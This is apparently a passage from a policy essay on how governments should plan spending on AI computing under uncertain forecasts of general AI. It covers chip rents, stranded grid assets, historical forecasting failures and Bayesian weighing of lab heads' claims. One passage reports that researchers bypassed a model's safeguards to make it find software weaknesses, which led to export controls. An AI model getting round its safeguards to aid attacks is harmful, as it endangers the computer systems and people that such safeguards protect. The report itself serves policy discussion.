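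The government already taxes these companies' profits at 21 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would entitle it to about another 4 per cent of each company's profits before tax. Congress could raise a similar sum by adding four points to the tax, which would cover every AI company, whether or not it volunteered. However, the tax would raise nothing from a company until it made a profit, and shares can rise in value for years before then.

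The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it also regulates, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a fifth, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $10 billion on paper. Officials might still regulate properly, but the company's lobbyists would have a new argument against the rule. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this conflict is part of the attraction for the companies, which may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

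Zuckerman also reports that economists on the left and the right have warned about the cost. Norway's wealth fund, now worth over $2 trillion, invests the country's oil revenue, whereas the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. Donated shares would require no borrowing, but the administration has been paying for others. In May it agreed to give $2 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in return for shares. If the next such deal involves a frontier lab, the price will depend heavily on how soon the buyer and the seller expect general AI, and the seller will know far more about its unreleased models than the government.

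## What a wrong forecast costs

The value of a data centre, a power line or a long supply contract depends partly on when general AI arrives, though a government may notice this only once its forecast has proved wrong. If general AI comes later than officials expected, the government owns equipment it does not need yet, and if it comes sooner, the government is short of chips and dependent on whoever has them. Officials can also get the date right and buy the wrong thing, such as a data centre that is good for training models but bad for running them.

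### Idle chips

An idle accelerator costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. An owner who switched everything off would still bear about $7.6 billion a year, or $21 million a day, of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost.

Britain has promised £400 million for the chips in its national AI supercomputer. If they last five years, each year they stand idle wastes about £80 million. Partial use is expensive too. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour to own and run (an invented figure), each useful hour costs $2.50 when it is busy 80 per cent of the time and $8 when it is busy 25 per cent of the time.

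If general AI arrives later than forecast, the chips bought for it will sit idle only if nobody wants them for anything else. General AI had not arrived by late 2026, yet for most of that year companies that rented out AI chips had no trouble finding customers.

### What chips rented for in 2026

The price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had expected rents to fall because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices from 1 October by 17 per cent for an H100 and 21 per cent for a B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. By late November, an index from the data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60 per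 cent more than a year before but still less than when the index began in September 2024, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

Then the price of the newest chips began to fall. SemiAnalysis told clients in the last week of November that SpaceX, which rents out some of its computing capacity, had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* adds that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a close relative of the H100. SpaceX was offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the going rate. If customers rented all of them for a year, SpaceX would take in about $2.2 billion, compared with $2.8 billion at the going rate.

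| Chip and kind of price | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | Up 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, Silicon Data index | About $1.95 (November 2025) | $3.11 (November 2026) | Up nearly 60% | 星島日報 |
| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | Up 17% | 钛媒体 |
| B300, Nebius list price | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) | Up 21% | 钛媒体 |
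| Blackwell, small SpaceX clusters | $15–15.50 | $10–12 (November 2026) | Down 20–35% | 钛媒体 |

Even the price at a given moment is uncertain. In mid-October one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An official who checked a supplier's quote against advertised prices could agree to pay almost 30 per cent more than other buyers.

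SpaceX's price cut may be less dramatic than it looks, since the new price roughly matches what it already charged Anthropic and Google for large blocks. There were other signs of a surplus. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups had committed to more capacity than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links part of the change to Washington's new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in south-east Asia, which may free some of that capacity for American labs.

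These prices are relevant to the dispute over how long chips last. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argues that the big technology firms overestimate how long their chips will last and will therefore understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If a chip cost $30,000 (an invented price), spreading that cost over six years instead of three would cut the yearly charge from $10,000 to $5,000 and raise reported profit by the difference.

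Rental prices in 2026 are evidence against him. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than in 2025, and SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. However, SemiAnalysis also sells price data and arranges some of these deals. A shortage also keeps old equipment in use that companies would retire in a glut. The website ZeroHedge has a gloomier explanation for the rise. It argues that lenders have become less willing to lend against chips, so companies that would have bought them must rent instead, which pushes up rents even if nobody needs more computing.

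Chips eventually lose much of their rental value. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median posted price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. If a ministry buys chips in 2027 for general AI it expects in 2029, and general AI doesn't arrive until 2035, its chips will probably be in the oldest group by then.

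The ministry could rent out its chips while it waited, but its most likely customers have based their own budgets on the same forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also expected the capital spending of five big technology firms to exceed the cash from their operations that quarter, making them more dependent on lenders and investors. If those investors came to think that general AI was twenty years away, the labs would rent less just when governments had chips to spare. Computing has plenty of uses short of general AI, as the rise in rents in 2026 shows, but we can't tell from that rise how much demand would remain if people stopped expecting general AI soon.

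### Contracts and power lines that outlast the forecast

A long contract with one supplier can cost as much as idle chips. Suppose a public body had agreed to rent 1,000 Blackwell chips from SpaceX for three years at $15 per chip per hour, shortly before the price fell to $11. It would pay $35 million a year more than a customer who signed after the drop, and it could not switch to better chips when they came out. A one-year contract would limit that loss, but many suppliers prefer two or three years, and in a shortage they can insist on the longer term.

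Power lines and substations last for decades, so they can still be useful if a data centre opens five years late. They become stranded assets, meaning they lose their use or value before their owner recovers the cost, if the data centre never opens or soon closes and nothing else nearby needs the power. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 illustrates the risk. It projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. But developers have planned far more projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can now support, and the agency does not expect them all to be built.

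A grid company in one of those places has to guess which projects are real. If it builds for all of them, other customers will pay for lines that nobody uses. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities regulator required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the power they had requested, even if they use less. That moves the cost of a wrong forecast to the company that made it. If the grid company builds for only some of the projects, whoever is last in the queue will go short of power, and that may include the companies that hope to put part of a Nordic and Baltic gigafactory in Finland.

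Reserved power also delays projects unrelated to AI, and unbuilt projects, unlike idle chips, don't appear in anyone's accounts. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned developers that some new housing in three west London boroughs might wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, largely because data centres had taken the capacity.

### Higher prices and longer queues

Officials who plan for general AI in 2040 and get it in 2030 will need chips at the same time as everybody else. A milder shortage occurred in early 2026, when demand for coding agents and image generators grew faster than suppliers had expected. A customer who waited from October to March to rent 1,000 H100s for a year paid about $20.6 million instead of $14.9 million.

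A government could easily afford an extra $5.7 million, but it might not have been able to get the chips at all. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Suppliers could choose their customers and dates, and demand more than 20 per cent of a long contract's price in advance. Public bodies compete badly on such terms because many need months to approve a contract and have little freedom to pay for a service before they receive it.

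General AI would attract far more customers than coding agents did. Epoch AI estimated in October that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so even the higher figure is one agent for every 21 workers. If such agents could do most intellectual work, companies would bid up the price until most would-be users dropped out, and a health service would be bidding against banks. The estimate rises to billions of agents if they use smaller, efficient open models, which developers publish for anyone to run. The harm to a late buyer therefore depends on how much computing general AI needs as well as when it arrives.

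Waiting has some advantages even if AI arrives early. Late buyers get newer chips, and high prices draw in new supply. Rents in November 2026 suggest that some shortages ease within a year. But a new electrical transformer or grid connection can take several years, and spending more does little to shorten the wait.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

In June 2026 foreign governments learned how quickly they could lose access to American AI. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether in America or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order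 gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. The company had a commercial interest in that result, though the government's own testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. By 30 June the administration had dropped the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to tell officials about malicious activity, to watch for security risks and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5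 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access for its other partners, including those abroad. Before the order, the EU had been in talks to get access for its cybersecurity agency. With little other leverage she could use in public, Ursula von der Leyen told leaders at the G7 summit on 17 June, with Anthropic's chief executive present, that it was in both sides' interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models" (The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026)).

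The block probably did very little harm to foreign governments. Fable 5 was three days old, so no tax office depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The harm would have been much greater if the blocked models had been in use for three years, or if the next best model had been far worse. Both would be more likely if general AI came sooner than a government had planned for. The government would then have adopted a foreign system in a hurry, without time to arrange a substitute or negotiate guarantees of access.

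A sovereign data centre would not have restored access either, because a state can own all the chips and still need the developer's permission to run a model. The state could have run an open model there instead. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, could identify the same weaknesses as Fable 5, so it was an adequate substitute for that task.

The next such order may be easier to impose. Anthropic's American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and suggests that companies consider ways to check their users' nationality. Once they can do that, the government could cut off foreigners while Americans keep access.

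### The right date and the wrong machines

An official who correctly predicts enormous demand for AI can still build the wrong kind of data center, because training a model and running it for customers have different requirements. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips on one site, joined by a very fast network and busy for weeks. The site can be far from any city, since no users are waiting for answers. Running a finished model involves millions of short requests, many at the same times of day, and users notice delays.

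After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many in remote regions with cheap electricity and most intended for training AI models. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, by some Chinese estimates, up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or roughly $1.80 per chip-hour. Most companies that had planned to train their own models had given up and now wanted chips near their customers. They gave up partly because DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had published strong models they could adapt.

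Beijing reacted within months. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the state planning agency was reviewing the data-centre sector and that many sites were running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. It also reported that local governments and companies had cancelled over 100 projects in 18 months, against 11 in 2023. The government began asking developers to show power contracts and expected use before it approved new projects. It also planned a national network, due by 2028, to sell the underused sites' surplus capacity. Pooling that capacity is hard because the sites use different makes of chip that do not easily share work.

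These local governments invested because they expected a boom in AI training, and I know of no evidence that they expected general AI by a particular date.

While the remote sites stood half empty, Chinese AI companies were renting Nvidia chips in south-east Asia, so China as a whole did not have too much good computing capacity.

Using old training chips to run models may be a less effective remedy than officials expect. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that many of the largest models run best on the newest systems, which link dozens of chips so closely that the chips share memory. Training, by contrast, was often cheapest on old H100s. A site full of ageing chips might therefore suit researchers who train modest models better than a hospital that wants to run a very large one.

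Governments also measure the computing power they buy in a way that leaves out memory. An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip calculates, but the number of agents a chip can serve often depends on how much memory it has. Two gigafactories could both meet the EU's minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents and still differ greatly in how many people they could serve.

A gigafactory could also fill its space and repay its lenders but fail to reduce the EU's dependence on American cloud companies, if those companies rented most of the space. The EU might depend on American money as well. Open Future cites research by the Dutch organisation SOMO, which found that American investors finance much of the expansion of European data centres.

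### Reactors in Washington State

Most forecasts of general AI cannot be checked yet, so older forecasts that can be are a useful guide to who pays for a mistake. In the early 1970s planners in the American north-west expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, which would nearly double it in ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a body that local public utilities had set up to build power stations, began five nuclear reactors to meet that demand. Growth then slowed sharply, partly because electricity became more expensive. At 2 per cent a year, demand rises by only 22 per cent in ten years.

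The estimated cost of the five reactors rose from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion. 88 utilities had signed contracts to pay for the last two whether or not they ever produced power. The System abandoned both in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's utilities had never had the authority to sign, and that summer the System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Only one of the five reactors ever ran. A federal agency had backed the debts of the first three, so its electricity customers paid for two reactors that were never finished.

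The planners had extended a trend that had held for decades, as forecasters of AI computing do now. The case also shows that a promise to buy reassures lenders only if the buyer can lawfully keep it. Lenders to the EU's gigafactories face a milder version of that problem, because most of the EU's funding for the projects depends on a budget it has not adopted.

A reactor takes about ten years to build and is worthless until it is finished, while a company can open one hall of a data centre within two years and order the next batch of chips only if the first is busy. The power stations that AI companies want governments to support are much more like the earlier reactors. In October 2024 Amazon agreed to fund early work on new reactors beside the one that was completed, partly to supply its data centres. The north-west did eventually need more nuclear power, but about forty years too late to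 help the bondholders.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate. The researchers based the project on logic programming, in which a machine draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down, and they designed special computers to work through many of these steps at once. They built the machines, but ordinary computers became faster every year and could soon run the same programs cheaply. Nobody managed to write down enough rules to make a machine generally intelligent. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry had spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million), and it gave the software away.

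For a rich country this was a modest loss, and the project trained many researchers. The forecast also cost other governments money. Fear of Japan helped to start Britain's £350 million Alvey programme and the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative.

The Japanese planners were right that AI would need computers that do many calculations in parallel. But they designed theirs to process logical rules, and today's accelerators do the arithmetic of neural networks. A government that designs hardware around one method of building AI takes the same risk now, and buying general-purpose chips reduces it.

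The failure of the Fifth Generation project is weak evidence about today's timelines. The project had no paying customers to show whether it was working, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $30 billion in the spring of 2026. That revenue means a government buying chips today could find other uses for them, though it does not prove that general AI is near.

### Operation Warp Speed

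In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid vaccine within months. It paid companies to build factories and make doses while trials were still running, and it spent roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. Of the six main candidates it backed, US regulators authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022. They did not authorise AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's during the emergency. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated that vaccination had prevented more than three million American deaths by November 2022.

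If the government had bought only AstraZeneca's vaccine, it would have had nothing to give Americans that winter. Suppose each of the six candidates had an independent 30 per cent chance of success (an invented figure). A single candidate would fail 70 per cent of the time, but all six would fail only about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). So the money spent on vaccines that failed was part of the cost of getting one that worked.

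The contracts also varied in who bore the risk. The government paid for much of Moderna's development, whereas Pfizer financed its own. Pfizer agreed to deliver 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only after regulators had authorised the vaccine. Its agreement resembles Britain's promise to buy AI chips that meet a specification and the EU's promise to pay for computing time once a site works.

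The case for AI spending is weaker than the case for vaccine spending was in 2020. Nobody had to forecast the need for a vaccine, because people were dying every day and each month saved had an obvious value. The government could also find out whether it had bought something useful. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and by November it had shown that vaccinated volunteers were far less likely to fall ill. No trial can test whether general AI will arrive in 2030, and chips bought for that date will lose much of their value before anyone knows.

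## What evidence a public body should ask of a forecaster

At an EU budget conference on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). Nobody could run a trial on this forecast, but campaigners found out where it came from.

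Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. The EU allocates 90 per cent of its money in advance and can move around less than 4 per cent of the total. She wanted the next budget, which starts in 2028, to "respond fast". She gave storms, floods and heatwaves as further reasons, and said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

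The natural disasters supported the same conclusion, so the forecast was probably not decisive. Her argument would hold even if both dates were wrong, because a 24-year shift in a forecast within about five years is a good reason not to fix a budget around any forecast. Her argument also suited the Commission, which would have more say over the money if less of it were committed in advance.

### Where the date came from

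The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the European Commission under the EU's access-to-documents rules what evidence the statement was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited professional knowledge within its departments, the scientific literature and four people. Three were company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer science professor who has won the Turing Award.

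On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her statement on AI (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The scientists called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to an extract in a Czech blog post (peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also thought that relying on such claims could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate the companies (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025).

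The scientists left Bengio out of their complaint, although he is the only one of the four people cited who does not run a company that profits from AI. Citing him would help the Commission most if he too had expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but a list of names does not show whether he did.

The Commission replied, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only pointing out that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future," its spokesperson added, "it's preparing for different scenarios." That is sensible, but von der Leyen had gone further in May when she said "we expect".

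The wording had grown more confident in stages. In his 2024 forecast of powerful AI, Amodei wrote "could". In February 2025, von der Leyen said in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May, "some" had become "we". AI improved during those months, but her listeners could not tell whether the Commission had new evidence or had just dropped the hedges.

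The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman because at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission responded that its staff use AI every day but always with human oversight. Using a chatbot to find a source does no harm if somebody then reads the source. But OpenAI's chief executive was one of the four witnesses, and an outsider could not tell how much of the evidence an official had found and how much had come from OpenAI's product.

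### Badly sourced and partly right

By December 2026 the forecast had come partly true. An OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but expert reviewers were still rejecting papers by AI agents that had to choose their own research question. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to fit both results. The older date of 2050 looks much worse than the one the scientists criticized, and nobody had asked the Commission where the 2050 date came from.

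The scientists were still right to complain about the evidence. If the Commission takes the progress of 2026 as proof that its method worked, it will consult the same people about its next question. That question might be how many accelerators the EU should buy, and Huang's advice on that would be much less reliable because his company sells them.

Mathematicians made a related complaint in June 2026 in the Leiden Declaration, which over 150 professors backed. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of AI, reports that they told governments not to "believe the hype" and warned that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. The OpenAI proof four months later did not refute them, because a proof shows only what a model can do in mathematics. But mathematicians also have something at stake. Leiden University (2026) quotes the hope that shared standards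 will protect human understanding and judgement, and links to a Dutch news story in which mathematicians ask what role they still have.

On 25 September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Science|Business traced the figure to a likely source, a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that reported a 39 per cent increase among company scientists using AI. MIT had disowned the paper four months before her speech, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

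The Commission did not deny that this was the source, but pointed to other studies, including an article in *Nature* that does not mention AI's effect on patents. None of the materials scientists Science|Business asked could name another source for the number. Several thought AI was helping their field, and one said it had been doing so for twenty years. So Zaharieva may have been right that AI will speed up materials science, but she had no grounds for "almost 40 per cent". She had made AI in science a priority, and the EU had set aside nearly €100 million for projects in 2026 and 2027.

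### How far an interested expert should move an official

Amodei, Altman and Huang know a great deal about AI, so officials should not ignore them. But the more likely they would be to make the same forecasts if general AI were not close, the weaker those forecasts are as evidence.

Suppose an official gives general AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose also that nine in ten lab heads would publicly forecast it if it were coming, and six in ten would do so even if it were not, because the forecast attracts investors and staff (all these figures are invented). In 100 such cases, general AI is coming in 20, and the lab head forecasts it in 18 of them. It is not coming in the other 80, and the lab head forecasts it in 48 of them. The forecast is therefore true in 18 of the 66 cases where the official hears it, or 27 per cent.

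The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or 27 per cent.

The same forecast from three lab heads is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts, because the three compete for the same investors, read the same research and hear each other's interviews. Once one has given an early date, the others have good reason to match it whatever they believe. Suppose an official starts at 20 per cent and the first statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 95 per cent of lab heads would then match it when the forecast was true and 85 per cent when it was false, each extra statement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and all three together bring the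 official to 32 per cent. Treating the statements as independent would give 46 per cent.

| What the official learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One lab head forecasts general AI by 2030 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Three lab heads do, counted as independent | 3.4 | 46% |
| Three lab heads do, allowing for shared incentives | 1.9 | 32% |
| A lab head declines to forecast it | 0.25 | 6% |
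| An independent expert forecasts it, who would do so six times in ten if it were true and once in ten if it were false | 6 | 60% |
| A study with untrustworthy data supports it | 1 | 20% |

One independent expert's forecast can be better evidence than those of three lab heads. Statements that interested parties make against their own interest are also very informative. If lab heads who believe general AI is coming nearly always say so, an official planning to spend on it should worry when one declines to. OpenAI similarly cautioned that its research would probably not speed up by as much as its own figures might suggest, and that caution deserves more trust than the figures.

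The earlier insurance example used invented figures, a £200 billion loss of which preparation would prevent a tenth. On those figures, a 27 per cent chance justifies spending up to £5.4 billion, and a 46 per cent chance justifies up to £9.2 billion. Counting three similar witnesses as independent would therefore raise the limit by nearly £4 billion.

The least certain number in the calculation is the six in ten lab heads assumed to make the forecast even if it were false. If only three in ten would, one statement would raise the probability to 43 per cent. If eight in ten would, one statement would raise it to only 22 per cent. Officials can estimate this share by checking how often company leaders gave early dates in the past and what happened afterwards. The share should be higher still for a hedged forecast, because almost anyone in the business would say that general AI "could" arrive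 by 2030, whether or not it was likely.

A forecast in a share prospectus is better evidence than one in an interview, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. The dates a lab uses to plan its own hiring and chip orders are better evidence still, and a public buyer can ask to see them.

### What to ask for

A public body should first ask for a definition that somebody else can check. "Approach human reasoning" doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or an examiner. A benefits office could instead test whether an AI system decides 500 cases with no more errors than its staff made on the same cases. The cases should never have been online, and the officials marking the decisions should not know which came from the system. A forecast that AI will pass this test by 2029 could be proved wrong, and a pass would be relevant to the office's own work.

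It should then ask for the probability of general AI by each of several dates. In February 2025, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view" (Fortune, 2025), but he gave neither a date nor a probability. An official could have asked for his probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2040. His answer might still have been too optimistic, but the official could have compared it with other people's and, a year later, asked him to explain any change.

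Probabilities also let a public body score a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 90 per cent chance each, and six happened. The forecaster's average Brier score, for which lower is better, would be 0.33. Someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

Forecasts of general AI by 2040 can't yet be scored, so officials should also ask the same forecasters about the next six or twelve months. For example, in March 2026 OpenAI could have forecast what share of its researchers' tasks its agents would finish alone in October, and anyone could later have checked that forecast against the published result. A lab that regularly overestimated progress on such questions would probably overestimate it for 2030 too. A good record would be weaker evidence about long-range forecasts, because a forecaster can be accurate about the next few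 months and still be badly wrong about the next decade.

Forecasters should declare their interests, and so should the officials and advisers who use the forecasts. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament asked for the declaration of interests of Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had just appointed to advise on the use of AI in industry (Euronews, 2026). He chairs Siemens, which sells industrial software. The Commission probably wanted him for his knowledge of factories, and a declaration would let it use that knowledge while discounting his advice on which products to buy. Campaigners have interests too. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, who helped write the criticism of von der Leyen, has a reputation as a critic to maintain, though he does not earn more when governments buy fewer computers.

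The second source should have independent evidence as well as independent funding. A professor who expects general AI in 2030 because of the labs' published charts adds a useful judgement about them but no new observations. METR's staff made their own observations during three months inside Anthropic, although they needed the company's permission. The EU can also consult its own experts. In June 2025, a month after the budget speech, it began recruiting a panel of independent AI experts under its AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The act requires the members to publish their interests. The panel mainly helps enforce the law, but the Commission could ask it to comment on any forecast that supports a large funding request.

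Finally, the public body should publish whether and how the forecast changed its decision. The lack of such an account has made the argument over von der Leyen's speech hard to settle. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that speculation costs taxpayers money. Its examples include the Commission's in-house chatbot, at about €7 million over three years, and the nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. But most of the cloud spending predates the forecasts that Shrishak and Birhane object to, and an office chatbot can be useful without general AI. Unless the Commission states what it would have spent without the forecast, critics can blame hype for any AI project and the Commission can deny it.

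A public body can usually explain in a few sentences how a forecast affected its spending. A ministry building a data centre, for example, could write that it gives general AI a 25 per cent chance by 2032, that it would have built the site anyway, and that the forecast led it to order 10,000 extra accelerators. If general AI were later expected to take longer, auditors would know to question the order for extra accelerators.

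### Rules that already exist

British officials already have to correct for optimism when they appraise spending proposals under the Treasury's Green Book. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias acknowledges that appraisers tend to be over-optimistic and tells them to adjust their estimates explicitly, using data from past or similar projects.

HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* supplies percentages for projects without better evidence, based on a 2002 study of how far past projects had overrun. Appraisers start with the highest figure for their type of project and reduce it as they show they have dealt with the causes of earlier overruns. For equipment and development projects, the range for capital cost is 10 to 200 per cent. An appraiser who put Britain's £750 million AI supercomputer in that category would start with an estimate of £2.25 billion and could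 reduce it to £825 million.

This method works better for estimating the cost of a supercomputer than for predicting the date of general AI. Builders' estimates are nearly always too low, so adding a percentage improves them. Forecasts of AI have been both too early and too late, and adding ten years to every date would have misled anyone planning for AI in mathematics. Officials can still compare a forecast with the record of similar ones before using it.

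The other British rulebook is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which covers the quality of analysis throughout government. Its first edition followed a government review of official modelling, ordered after errors in a model led to the collapse of the 2012 competition to run trains on Britain's west coast main line. *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), written by a member of the new edition's team and published by the Government Actuary's Department, describes the book's aims as high-quality analysis and openness about assumptions and uncertainty. The book has somebody other than the analyst check the work. A competent checker would notice three lab heads counted as independent witnesses, but only if an analyst had written the calculation down, and a minister can give a date in a speech without anyone having built a model.

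American intelligence analysts work under the rules that come closest to these standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2015, requires them to describe how credible their sources are, to separate evidence from their own assumptions, to consider alternatives and to explain why a judgement has changed. It also defines words about probability. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, and "likely" 55 to 80.

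In these terms, the official in the example should call general AI by 2030 "unlikely" after hearing from one lab head or from three. Using the mistaken 46 per cent, the official would call it a "roughly even chance", and a minister reading a one-page brief might decide differently as a result. Analysts must also separate the probability of an event from their confidence in the judgement. They could write that human-level reasoning by the end of 2026 was unlikely, and in a separate sentence that their confidence was low because most of the people they relied on sold AI.

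The directive's probability terms are too coarse for deciding how much to spend. A 20 per cent chance and a 45 per cent chance can both be "unlikely", although the second justifies more than twice the spending. The directive also binds only intelligence agencies, so a budget office does not have to follow it. Jay Clayton is well placed to extend it, since he is America's director of national intelligence and also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

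None of these rules requires officials to score their forecasts publicly, but Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility does this for economic forecasts. The government set it up in 2010, partly because voters and investors had stopped trusting chancellors' own predictions. It produces the official economic forecasts and regularly publishes reports on how wrong the earlier ones were. A similar office, or a small team within this one, could publish probabilities for general AI every year and score them as outcomes became known.

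### What only the labs know

A rule of always discounting AI companies' forecasts could leave a government relying on the people who know least, because outside experts have not seen the unreleased models. In early 2025, Fortune reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared most academics' doubts about existing methods. Officials who relied on those academics alone would have been less prepared for 2026 than officials who believed Amodei.

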